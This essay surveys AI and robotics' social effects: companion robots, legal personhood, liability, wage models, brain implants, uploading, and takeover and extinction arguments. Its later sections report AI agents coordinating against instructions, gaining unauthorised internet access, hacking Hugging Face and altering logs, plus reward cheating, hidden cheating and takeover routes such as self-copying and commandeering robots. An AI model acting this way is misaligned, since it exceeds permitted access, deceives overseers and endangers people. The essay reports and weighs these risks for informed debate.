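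Supporters of companion robots can partly answer the charge of deception by pointing out that many residents know Paro is a machine, and that people enjoy films without believing the characters exist. This answer fails for someone with advanced dementia who takes the seal for a living animal, and such people are among its main users. The trials can't settle the dispute, because a person may be both happier and deceived. People's view of the seal will depend on whether they think comfort is what matters or believe affection has value only if another being returns it.

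The worry that robots reduce human contact can be tested, and the early evidence is mixed. Robinson and colleagues found that residents talked to each other more when Paro was in the room, whereas Wright saw staff talking to residents less. Trials of ten or twelve weeks are too short to show whether relatives visit less often in the third year. The effect may depend on how much contact a resident would otherwise have. A robot can't replace visitors for someone who has none, but it might still give the care home an excuse not to look for some.

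More capable AI would increase both the benefits and the risks. Paro can only squeak and wriggle, while a humanoid with a modern language model can remember a person's grandchildren and ask after them every morning. Its maker may also profit from keeping that person attached to it. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry invited comments on a plan for mandatory rules, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The rules would require humanoids to identify themselves as robots whenever they are on, forbid them from encouraging emotional dependence, and let users switch off the emotional mode with one touch. The ban on encouraging dependence will be hard to enforce, because the same friendly question may comfort one person and make another dependent.

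### The proposal to make robots legal persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. In the long run, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for paying for any damage they caused. A legal person doesn't need a mind, since companies are legal persons too. Parliament was worried that a robot that learns might do something neither its programmer nor its owner could have foreseen, and that the victim might then have nobody to sue. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

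More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics, including Noel Sharkey, opposed the idea of legal personhood for robots in an open letter in 2018. They thought the European Parliament had an exaggerated view of what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They argued that robots with the status of natural persons would acquire human rights, such as the right to dignity or to pay. If robots had the status of companies, people would still have to make decisions for them. The critics also feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility.

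The proposal to give robots legal personhood is weakest on compensation. A robot owns nothing, so a victim who sues it gets paid only if some person or company has put money aside. An insurance scheme can do that without making the robot a legal person, as car insurance does. The European Commission didn't take up the idea, and in 2020 the European Parliament itself decided that AI systems need no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

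Much greater intelligence wouldn't automatically make robots legal persons. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, although a river has no intelligence. Legislators grant the status when they find it useful or think it is required for justice. If they came to believe that some machines could suffer, they would have a reason to protect those machines that is unrelated to liability for injuries.

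### Who pays when a learning robot does harm

The European Union extended the liability of manufacturers instead of creating electronic persons. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so it should cover the first NEOs in Europe. The directive treats software as a product, and victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

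Suppose that a household robot spills boiling water on a guest. The outcome depends on the cause, and details vary between countries:

| Cause of the accident | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|
| A badly designed finger joint breaks | The manufacturer |
| A software update weakens the robot's grip | The manufacturer, if it controls the updates |
| The robot learned an unsafe grip in the owner's kitchen | The manufacturer, if a court considers the robot defective |
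| A remote operator makes a careless movement | The operator's employer |
| The owner ignored a warning not to use the robot near hot water | The owner, at least in part |

In the third case, the directive requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability just by showing that nobody programmed the dangerous grip. It can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. The defence could be strong for a robot whose behaviour depends on thousands of hours in one kitchen.

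Proving the cause may be harder than naming the responsible party. The guest doesn't know whether software, a worn motor or a person controlling the arm from California caused the accident. Under the new rules, a court can order the company to hand over evidence such as the robot's records, and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also ease the burden of proof when a product is too complicated for the victim to explain. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims who sue over careless use of AI but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

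In the United States, where 1X plans its first deliveries, liability depends mainly on state law. Courts there have long dealt with defective machines but have decided few cases about machines whose behaviour changes after the sale.

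## Human work and income when machines can do every job

If a robot can lift a patient or cook a meal as well as a person, an employer will compare the cost of the robot with the person's wage. Economic models suggest that wages could rise as long as people remain necessary for some tasks, then fall once machines can do nearly all of them. By then the economy would be much richer, so people could live well without working if they owned some of the machines or received part of the income from them. Economists can't yet test these models with employment data from 2026.

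### Why wages could rise before they fall

Machines that do part of a job can raise people's pay for the rest. In the earlier example of a town where robots make building parts but can't work on site, each worker helps complete twice as many houses, so builders can afford to pay more. If the robots then learn site work, a builder has no reason to pay a person more than a robot costs.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as a large number of small tasks and assumes that machines learn the simplest ones first. The table gives illustrative figures from the paper's formula for an economy with ten machines for every worker. The figures assume that a machine does as much as a person on any task it can do, and that extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another.

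| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70 percent | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80 percent | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90 percent | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| All | 11.0 | 1 |

The wage rises until machines can do about 70 percent of tasks, because people concentrate on fewer tasks and the rest of production depends on them. After that, the wage falls because there are too many people for the tasks that only they can do. At about 91 percent, some people have to return to tasks that machines can also do, where a person's work is worth no more than one machine's. The wage is then back at its starting level, although output is eleven times as high.

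The number of machines also grows, which helps workers by making human labour relatively scarcer. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. With the values they chose, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines learn 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 percent a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages can fall this way even if machines never learn every task.

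Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines learn 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
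| Bout of automation | Machines learn many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. This assumes that a fully automated economy produces output worth half the value of its machines each year, close to the figure Davidson and Hadshar used for American factories. With the same inputs, the collapse leaves wages at about 36 percent of their starting level. That would be a disaster for most families, though in a rich country it would still be well above starvation level.

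The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If a tenth of all income goes to the owners of these resources, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if machines also do research, better technology makes each hour of human work more productive, and wages can start growing again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh consider both effects likely, but they didn't combine them in one model.

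### A ceiling on what people can earn

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines what would happen to wages if AI could do any work given enough computing power, and computing power kept growing. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and "supplementary" if it can. Energy production and science are likely bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Employers won't pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work, so that cost caps wages. Supplementary work pays less than the cap, because otherwise employers would automate it too.

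A robot sets a ceiling in the same way. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a robot costs $30,000, works 25,000 hours before it wears out, and costs $1 an hour to run. An hour of its work then costs

30,000 / 25,000 + 1 = $2.20

If a robot that costs $2.20 an hour works as fast and as well as a person, an employer has no financial reason to pay the person more than that. If the robot is half as fast, the ceiling is $4.40. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) uses the same comparison, defining AI as competitive when the cost of replacing a task falls to the wage. The ceiling falls this low only when employers can get as many robots as they want. During a shortage, a robot's owner might rent it out for $25 an hour, and a person could charge about as much.

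For someone who earns $30 an hour today, $2.20 would be a cut of 93 percent. They would be no worse off if prices fell by the same proportion. Things that robots make would become much cheaper, but land would not, and it might become more expensive if data centres and factories competed for it.

Restrepo finds that total wages would stay above their level before AGI, because otherwise workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as before. His proof assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Workers in a real zone would also need land and energy, and they would have to outbid AI companies for them. The proof also starts from an economy with no computing power. Similarly, in the first table above, the wage under full automation matches the wage without any automation, but today's workers already benefit from machines, so their wages have further to fall.

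Restrepo also expects the share of income that goes to wages to approach zero, but this could take a long time. He cites estimates that all the world's computers together perform 10²¹ operations a second and that one brain performs at least 10¹⁶. By those estimates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers, though an AI might do a job with much less computation than a brain uses.

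How hard the change is on workers depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If nobody yet knows how to automate an occupation, its pay can drop as soon as somebody finds a method, while people in jobs that AI still can't do earn unusually high wages.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

A lawyer still hires a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. The secretary is worse at both jobs but gives up less by typing, which economists call a comparative advantage.

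In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith applies the idea to machines that are better than people at everything. Suppose a given amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. The computing power goes to engineering, and the patient sees the human doctor.

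This works only while computing power is scarce. If the computing for an appointment costs less than $800, the patient does better with the AI even if the human doctor works for free. Smith expects the price to stay high however much computing power exists, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory's simplifying assumptions stop holding once AI is strong enough.

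Comparative advantage guarantees that people will always have something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover food and rent. Smith himself discusses horses, which never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things. Their numbers collapsed because land and human effort had more profitable uses than keeping them. People could be in a similar position if AI companies bid up the price of energy and land, so Smith favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres may use.

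Matthew Barnett thinks wages will probably fall too low to live on in the long run. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he guesses the chance of this is one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. He thinks new technology may keep wages up for many years, but that progress must eventually slow while land and energy remain limited. A machine that needs less energy than a person could then do the same work for less money than a person needs to live on.

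### Why people might keep working anyway

Customers may want a human even when a machine is better. Chess programs have been better than every human player for years, and people still follow human tournaments. Such demand could support a lot of work. If the economy grew to ten times its present size and people spent a tenth of their income on human service, those workers would together earn as much as the whole economy produces today.

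Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is strong enough in most jobs. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. His objection is convincing for medicine, where people mainly want the result, but much less so for sport or live music, where they pay to see a human perform.

The law may also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give judges, lawmakers and priests as examples. In their model, wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even after machines can do everything. But it would be hard to defend human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer. A government could also slow automation across the whole economy. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this keeps wages growing, but the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

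A shortage of machines would protect jobs for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million leading AI agents at once. Working around the clock, they would match the hours of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, while the world has more than three billion workers. But more efficient open models could run in the billions, so office jobs may not be protected for long. Physical jobs should be protected for longer, since companies had shipped only tens of thousands of humanoid robots by late 2026.

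### What payrolls show so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. They found no widespread job losses from AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11 percent since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

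Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Employment fell largely in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and it is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google dispute the cause of the gap and blame higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work. They do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they list weaknesses in their own evidence: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller effect.

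A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, mentions studies in the United States and Britain that found similar declines in hiring, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so AI is unlikely to explain the earliest part of the decline.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be weak evidence of what happens in a world with capable robots. The young people who missed out on office jobs could still look for work that software can't do, and robots would remove that option. Healthy employment today doesn't rule out a later collapse, since wages in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario rise at first and then collapse.

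### Who would own the income

If wages collapse, most income will go to whoever owns the machines. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people would still be much better off because they also receive income from investments. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. People with no investments would not receive that income, and the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 percent of the country's household wealth.

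In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more unequal. The best returns increasingly go to people who can invest in private companies, which ordinary retirement savers usually can't do. Anthropic's planned share sale would let the public buy into one such company, but only after much of its growth. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have grown richer by combining imported machinery with cheap labour, and cheap labour would no longer be an advantage.

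Governments would lose revenue just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI may erode taxes on both wages and consumption. The main proposals for raising and sharing the money each have a serious weakness:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Universal income | The state taxes the owners of machines and pays everyone | People with no other income depend on whoever controls the payments |
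| Public computing power | The state treats computing power like land and shares out the returns | Companies have to build data centres, and may build fewer |
| Consumption tax | People pay when they spend, wherever their income comes from | It raises too little once AI systems use most resources |
| Tax on robots or computing | Companies pay for each robot or unit of computing | It discourages investment and may drive it abroad |
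| Global tax on capital | Rates rise with wealth | Owners move their wealth to countries that refuse to join |
| Public investment fund | The state buys shares and pays out dividends | Taxpayers lose money if the AI boom fails |
| Windfall clause | AI companies promise in advance to share extreme profits | A voluntary promise may be hard to enforce |

In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes first and tax AI systems themselves later. They compare this to forestry, where an owner who cuts fewer trees this year has more to cut in ten years. A patient society would likewise tax fast-growing AI lightly at first. They would also distinguish services that people enjoy directly from machines that produce other things. A tax on a household robot would mainly affect its owner's comfort, whereas a tax on a factory robot would slow growth.

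Trammell and Patel think a steep global tax on capital is almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unusually generous. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes this, along with their claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero. He asks who would really pay such a tax and how countries would coordinate it. In today's economy, workers may pay part of a tax on capital, because companies respond by investing less, which slows wage growth. This objection is much weaker under full automation. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages then no longer depend on the number of machines, so lower investment would not reduce them, though it would leave less income to share.

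## Merging with machines, losing control to them, or dying out

A fair share of the machines' income would be worth little to people who had no control over them. Chalmers listed four possible outcomes for people in a world with far more intelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, in which people join with the machines or become machines themselves. Other writers predict that AI will seize control and perhaps kill everyone, or that people will lose influence so slowly that there is never a takeover to resist.

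### Joining the machines

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with AI by connecting their brains to it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will travel through the blood vessels to the brain. They would link the outer layers of the neocortex, which we use for abstract thought, to computers elsewhere. Other robots would repair the body from the bloodstream. By 2045, his date for the singularity, most of our thinking would take place outside our heads.

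For this to happen, engineers have to build the robots, get them safely into the brain, and learn to exchange signals with millions of neurons without disturbing them. The added computing power must then become part of the person's own mind, rather than a fast tool the person consults. Work on these robots is at a very early stage. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich steered a magnetic capsule through the blood vessels of pigs to deliver drugs, but such a capsule can't read signals from neurons.

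Brain implants are further along, though they require surgery. Musk's company Neuralink makes one with 1,024 electrodes. Its first volunteer, who is paralysed, received the implant in January 2024 and learned to move a cursor by thinking, although most of the threads that carry the electrodes soon slipped out of place. By January 2026 the company had 21 volunteers. Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that an implant with 256 electrodes had let a man with a paralysing nerve disease talk through a computer. The system got 97.5 percent of his words right at about 32 words a minute, while most people speak four or five times as fast. These devices partly restore lost abilities, but they haven't made healthy people more intelligent.

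Neuralink's implant has one electrode for every 84 million of the brain's approximately 86 billion neurons. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, an implant with one electrode for every thousand neurons is more than a century away. AI might speed this up, but then the AI would arrive before the merger meant to help people keep up with it.

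The main objection to merging with machines is that the human part may soon contribute nothing, and better implants wouldn't change that. If a merger multiplies someone's intelligence a millionfold, as Kurzweil predicted in a 2024 interview, the original brain supplies about a millionth of the total. In chess, for example, a good player working with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years after Deep Blue's victory, but as the programs improved, the human's corrections stopped helping. Kurzweil regards the enlarged mind as still human because it grows out of a human one, but an employer or an army might leave out the human part because it is slow.

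In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec was less concerned with whether today's people keep up. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture and continue without its biology. That is a good end for humanity only if the machines inherit some of our values as well as our knowledge, since a machine could memorize every human book without caring about anything in them. The machines might also have no experiences, in which case they couldn't enjoy the culture they inherited.

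### Whether an upload would be you

Moravec also imagined how a living person could join these descendants. A robot surgeon would scan the brain layer by layer, replace each layer with a simulation, and let the awake patient check that nothing feels different. At the end, the patient's mind would run on a computer.

Uploading requires knowing which details of a brain matter and capturing all of them in a scan. Scientists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't simulate everything the living worm does, partly because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple simulation based on that map correctly predicted which neurons make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But a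 human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and researchers have to cut a brain into thin slices to map it this way.

Even a perfect simulation would leave open the philosophical questions of whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Chalmers set out an argument for each side of the second question. In the argument against, a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it. The copy wakes up in a computer while Dave is still sitting in the chair, so the copy seems to be somebody else. Destroying the original during the scan doesn't obviously turn the copy into Dave, and may just mean that Dave has died.

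Suppose instead that doctors replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in any particular month. If he survives each step, he survives all hundred and ends up entirely artificial. Chalmers was fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading and much less sure about the sudden kind. His argument isn't conclusive, because many small changes can add up to a large one, as when someone goes bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald. But anyone who rejects the argument has to explain what Dave loses and at what point he loses it.

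An uploaded person would also depend on whoever supplies the electricity and repairs the computer. Uploading therefore doesn't remove the problem of control.

### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

People who warn of "losing control" mean different events. thezvi distinguishes a point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome, from a visible takeover and from everyone's death. These could be years apart, and the first could pass without anyone noticing.

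Chan and colleagues describe three dangers of an intelligence explosion. First, dangerous abilities could spread faster than society can adapt. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Second, people could lose oversight of AI as it takes over research, because they would have fewer chances to notice problems and less expertise to fix them. A system with the wrong goals might even tamper with the training of its successors. Third, a company, a government or part of one could gain such an advantage that courts, rivals and voters could no longer restrain it.

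In their account, human extinction is the extreme outcome of people losing oversight of AI, but they stress that all of this is uncertain. AI may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give people more time to respond. It could also speed up safety research.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, are far more certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes an argument with roughly these steps:

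1. Developers train AI systems and don't write their goals by hand, so they can't choose exactly what a system will want.
2. A superintelligence produced this way will want strange things and won't care about people.
3. It will be able to defeat any attempt to stop it.
4. It will use the Earth's resources for its own ends, leaving people without what they need to live.

Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that people tend to die "as a side effect", so the argument doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, says that being useful is unlikely to keep people alive, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. The book includes a detailed story of an AI takeover, which *Resources for Part II* says is not a prediction. The pair think the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, as in a game against Deep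 Blue. They also deny that the book's title claims complete certainty, and in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare it to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

The second step is the most doubtful. An AI might end up with some concern for people even if developers can't give it exactly the values they intend. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and a system with slightly wrong values might still leave people alone. A superintelligence could probably spare humanity a small part of its resources with little effect on its other goals, so even a little concern might be enough for survival. Yudkowsky and Soares think even that much is unlikely, and nobody can yet test a superintelligence to find out.

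That difficulty is itself an objection. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who defended full automation of work, criticised the book's scenarios in "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". According to the theory, a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win. If good behaviour in today's AI therefore doesn't count against the theory, it is hard to say what would.

El Louadi argues that the evidence is already against it. He points out that language models tend to flatter their users, which looks more like excessive deference than ambition, and claims that standard training methods have greatly reduced the rate of catastrophic failures. But a model that flatters people may be pursuing their approval rather than their interests. His evidence also ends in 2025, before the most worrying incident so far.

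### Christiano's warning

In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's AI institute, considers this close to the pattern an attempted takeover would follow. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reprints three lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026. In his view, current training produces systems that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some systems learn to cheat less visibly. A capable enough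 system might find that the surest way to a high score is to control whoever awards it, and that people are an obstacle because they would take that control back.

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises how Christiano thinks humans could lose control to machines. A group of rogue AI agents gains control of the company that made it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and finally overthrow the American government.

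Christiano gave several probabilities, which depend on different conditions:

| Event | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | about 1 in 3 | Development doesn't slow down |
| AI takeover within a year | nearer 10 percent than 1 percent | None stated |
| AI takeover at some point | about 1 in 2 | Developers take the fastest and easiest route |

The one-year figures come from Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Multiplying the first and last gives about 17 percent, which roughly fits Christiano's remark that the one-year risk would be significantly above 10 percent if developers proceeded at full speed. But he said in the lectures that his numbers are subjective and that no quantitative model or set of comparable events supports any such number. By "takeover" he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people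 could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover, but his definition doesn't require extinction.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, speaking for himself, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms "right now". That makes it hard to dismiss his warning of an AI takeover as advertising for OpenAI's products.

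The scenario can fail at several points. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with Christiano but notes that an AI might stop once it had a high score, might judge a takeover too risky, or might get caught while people could still reverse the damage. The step from cheating on a test to overthrowing a government has the least evidence behind it. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can cooperate against their instructions, but those agents had a narrow goal and people regained control.

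Other specialists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, says 10 percent is not an unreasonable estimate. The researcher and author Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but sees no credible way for AI to cause human extinction in the near term.

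### Why robots matter to human survival

An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would soon stop running, because power stations would fail and chips would wear out with nobody to replace them. Ajeya Cotra of METR therefore treats "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone, meaning AI that controls enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain itself and grow without human help. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she says AI would apparently have to be self-sufficient to drive humans completely extinct.

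Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10 percent chance even within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is mainly their software, which is improving fast, while Lee emphasises hands, durability and repair. He expects companies to automate 95 or 99 percent of a job with specialised machines and hire someone for the rest, which is spread around the world. If AI needs a mineral from Chile, for example, someone has to be at the mine when a machine breaks.

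Factories also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because chips are profitable, and that a more intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error.

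Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Suppose the number is 30 million and one humanoid robot could replace each person. Companies had shipped roughly 58,000 humanoids by September 2026, so the number of robots would have to double nine times. That would take nine years at one doubling a year, or eighteen at one every two years. The robots would also have to work as well as people, which today's can't. AI might find a shorter path, perhaps through tiny machines based on biology, but that is much more speculative.

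An AI that depends on people could still take control by paying, deceiving or threatening them into acting for it. It could hire a firm to build a data centre, and if it paid on time, the builders would have no reason to ask who the client was. Lee accepts that an AI could in principle run a society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by coming to rival it in numbers and resources.

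An AI that relied on tens of millions of workers would have to keep much of civilisation going, because those workers need food, transport, hospitals and a reason to work. They could also strike if they discovered that an AI was in charge. This reliance protects people less as the AI needs fewer workers. Cotra points out that once AI needs only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, it could manage with a small group of volunteers or captives.

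Capable robots remove one reason for an AI to keep people alive and give it more ways to use force. In his second lecture, Christiano warned that AI might commandeer robots, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If the takeover he fears came in 2027, the AI would still need many people, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have little reason to cause immediate extinction. An AI that didn't plan that far ahead, or that miscalculated, could still cause extinction, for instance by releasing a virus.

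### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI ever disobeyed an instruction. In their view, companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler who mistreats everyone risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. If AI does the work, produces the taxable income and fights the wars, the pressure to serve people disappears.

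States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Many can pay their officials and police without taxing ordinary people much, and they tend to give those people less say. Under full automation, every state might be in a similar position. Competition between countries would discourage each from insisting on human officers and managers. As people came to rely on AI for news, art and company, culture could change in the same way. Each change would also make the others harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws.

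The process would end in permanent disempowerment only if people also failed to use the formal powers they still had. They would still vote and own property, and honest AI advisers could warn them what was happening and suggest remedies. Retired people no longer work or fight, yet they have great political influence in many democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one since.

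These examples show that people don't automatically lose their rights when an institution stops needing their labour. The examples are only partly reassuring, though, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway still needs its citizens to run the country. Similarly, Chan and colleagues argue that anyone staging a coup today needs the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, and that automation would reduce that number. A robot army might obey an order that human soldiers would refuse.

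Gradual disempowerment could also eventually lead to extinction if governments and companies kept giving land and energy to more productive uses than feeding people. This could happen without anyone deciding to harm them.

### Forecasts of a good outcome

The same abilities could make life much better. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He thought this might eliminate most cancers, prevent nearly all infectious diseases and double the human lifespan. His prediction assumes that AI could speed up discovery about tenfold despite slow experiments and clinical trials. People who share Chollet's doubts would question that assumption.

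In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumed that humanity had avoided every disaster and developed nearly all possible technology, and asked what people would then do with their lives. Losing paid work would be relatively easy to handle, because people could still raise children, exercise or learn. But a robot might be a better parent, a pill might replace exercise, and a machine might put knowledge directly into the brain. Bostrom thinks people could still find pleasure, rich experiences and purposes they set themselves, as they do when they play games. He explores what a good outcome would be like, without arguing that we will get one.

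### Religious hope, ideology and truth

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions resemble Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, a troubled present gives way to a perfect new world, and believers exchange their failing bodies for better, immortal ones. The resemblance is strongest for uploading and weakest for the economic models, which don't involve eternal life.

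The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, belief in the singularity, and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse both help to justify building AGI, while companies harm people now through exploited labour and biased systems. El Louadi similarly calls the extinction argument an ideological distraction from the concentration of wealth and computing power.

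These critics may be right about some people's motives, but a motive can't show that a belief is false. Fear of death might explain why Kurzweil hopes for nanorobots, but the case against his dates rests on evidence about electrodes and blood vessels. Sceptics have motives too. Barnett and his co-authors run a company that would lose business if governments halted automation, but their objections to Yudkowsky and Soares still deserve an answer.

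A forecaster's motives matter more when a claim has to be taken on trust. Nobody can check a subjective estimate of 10 percent the way they can check how many neurons an implant records, so it is reasonable to ask what the forecaster stands to gain and how accurate their earlier forecasts were. As for distraction, some policies would address both sets of concerns. Chan and colleagues count the concentration of power among their three dangers, and want governments to require AI companies to report how far they have automated their own research.
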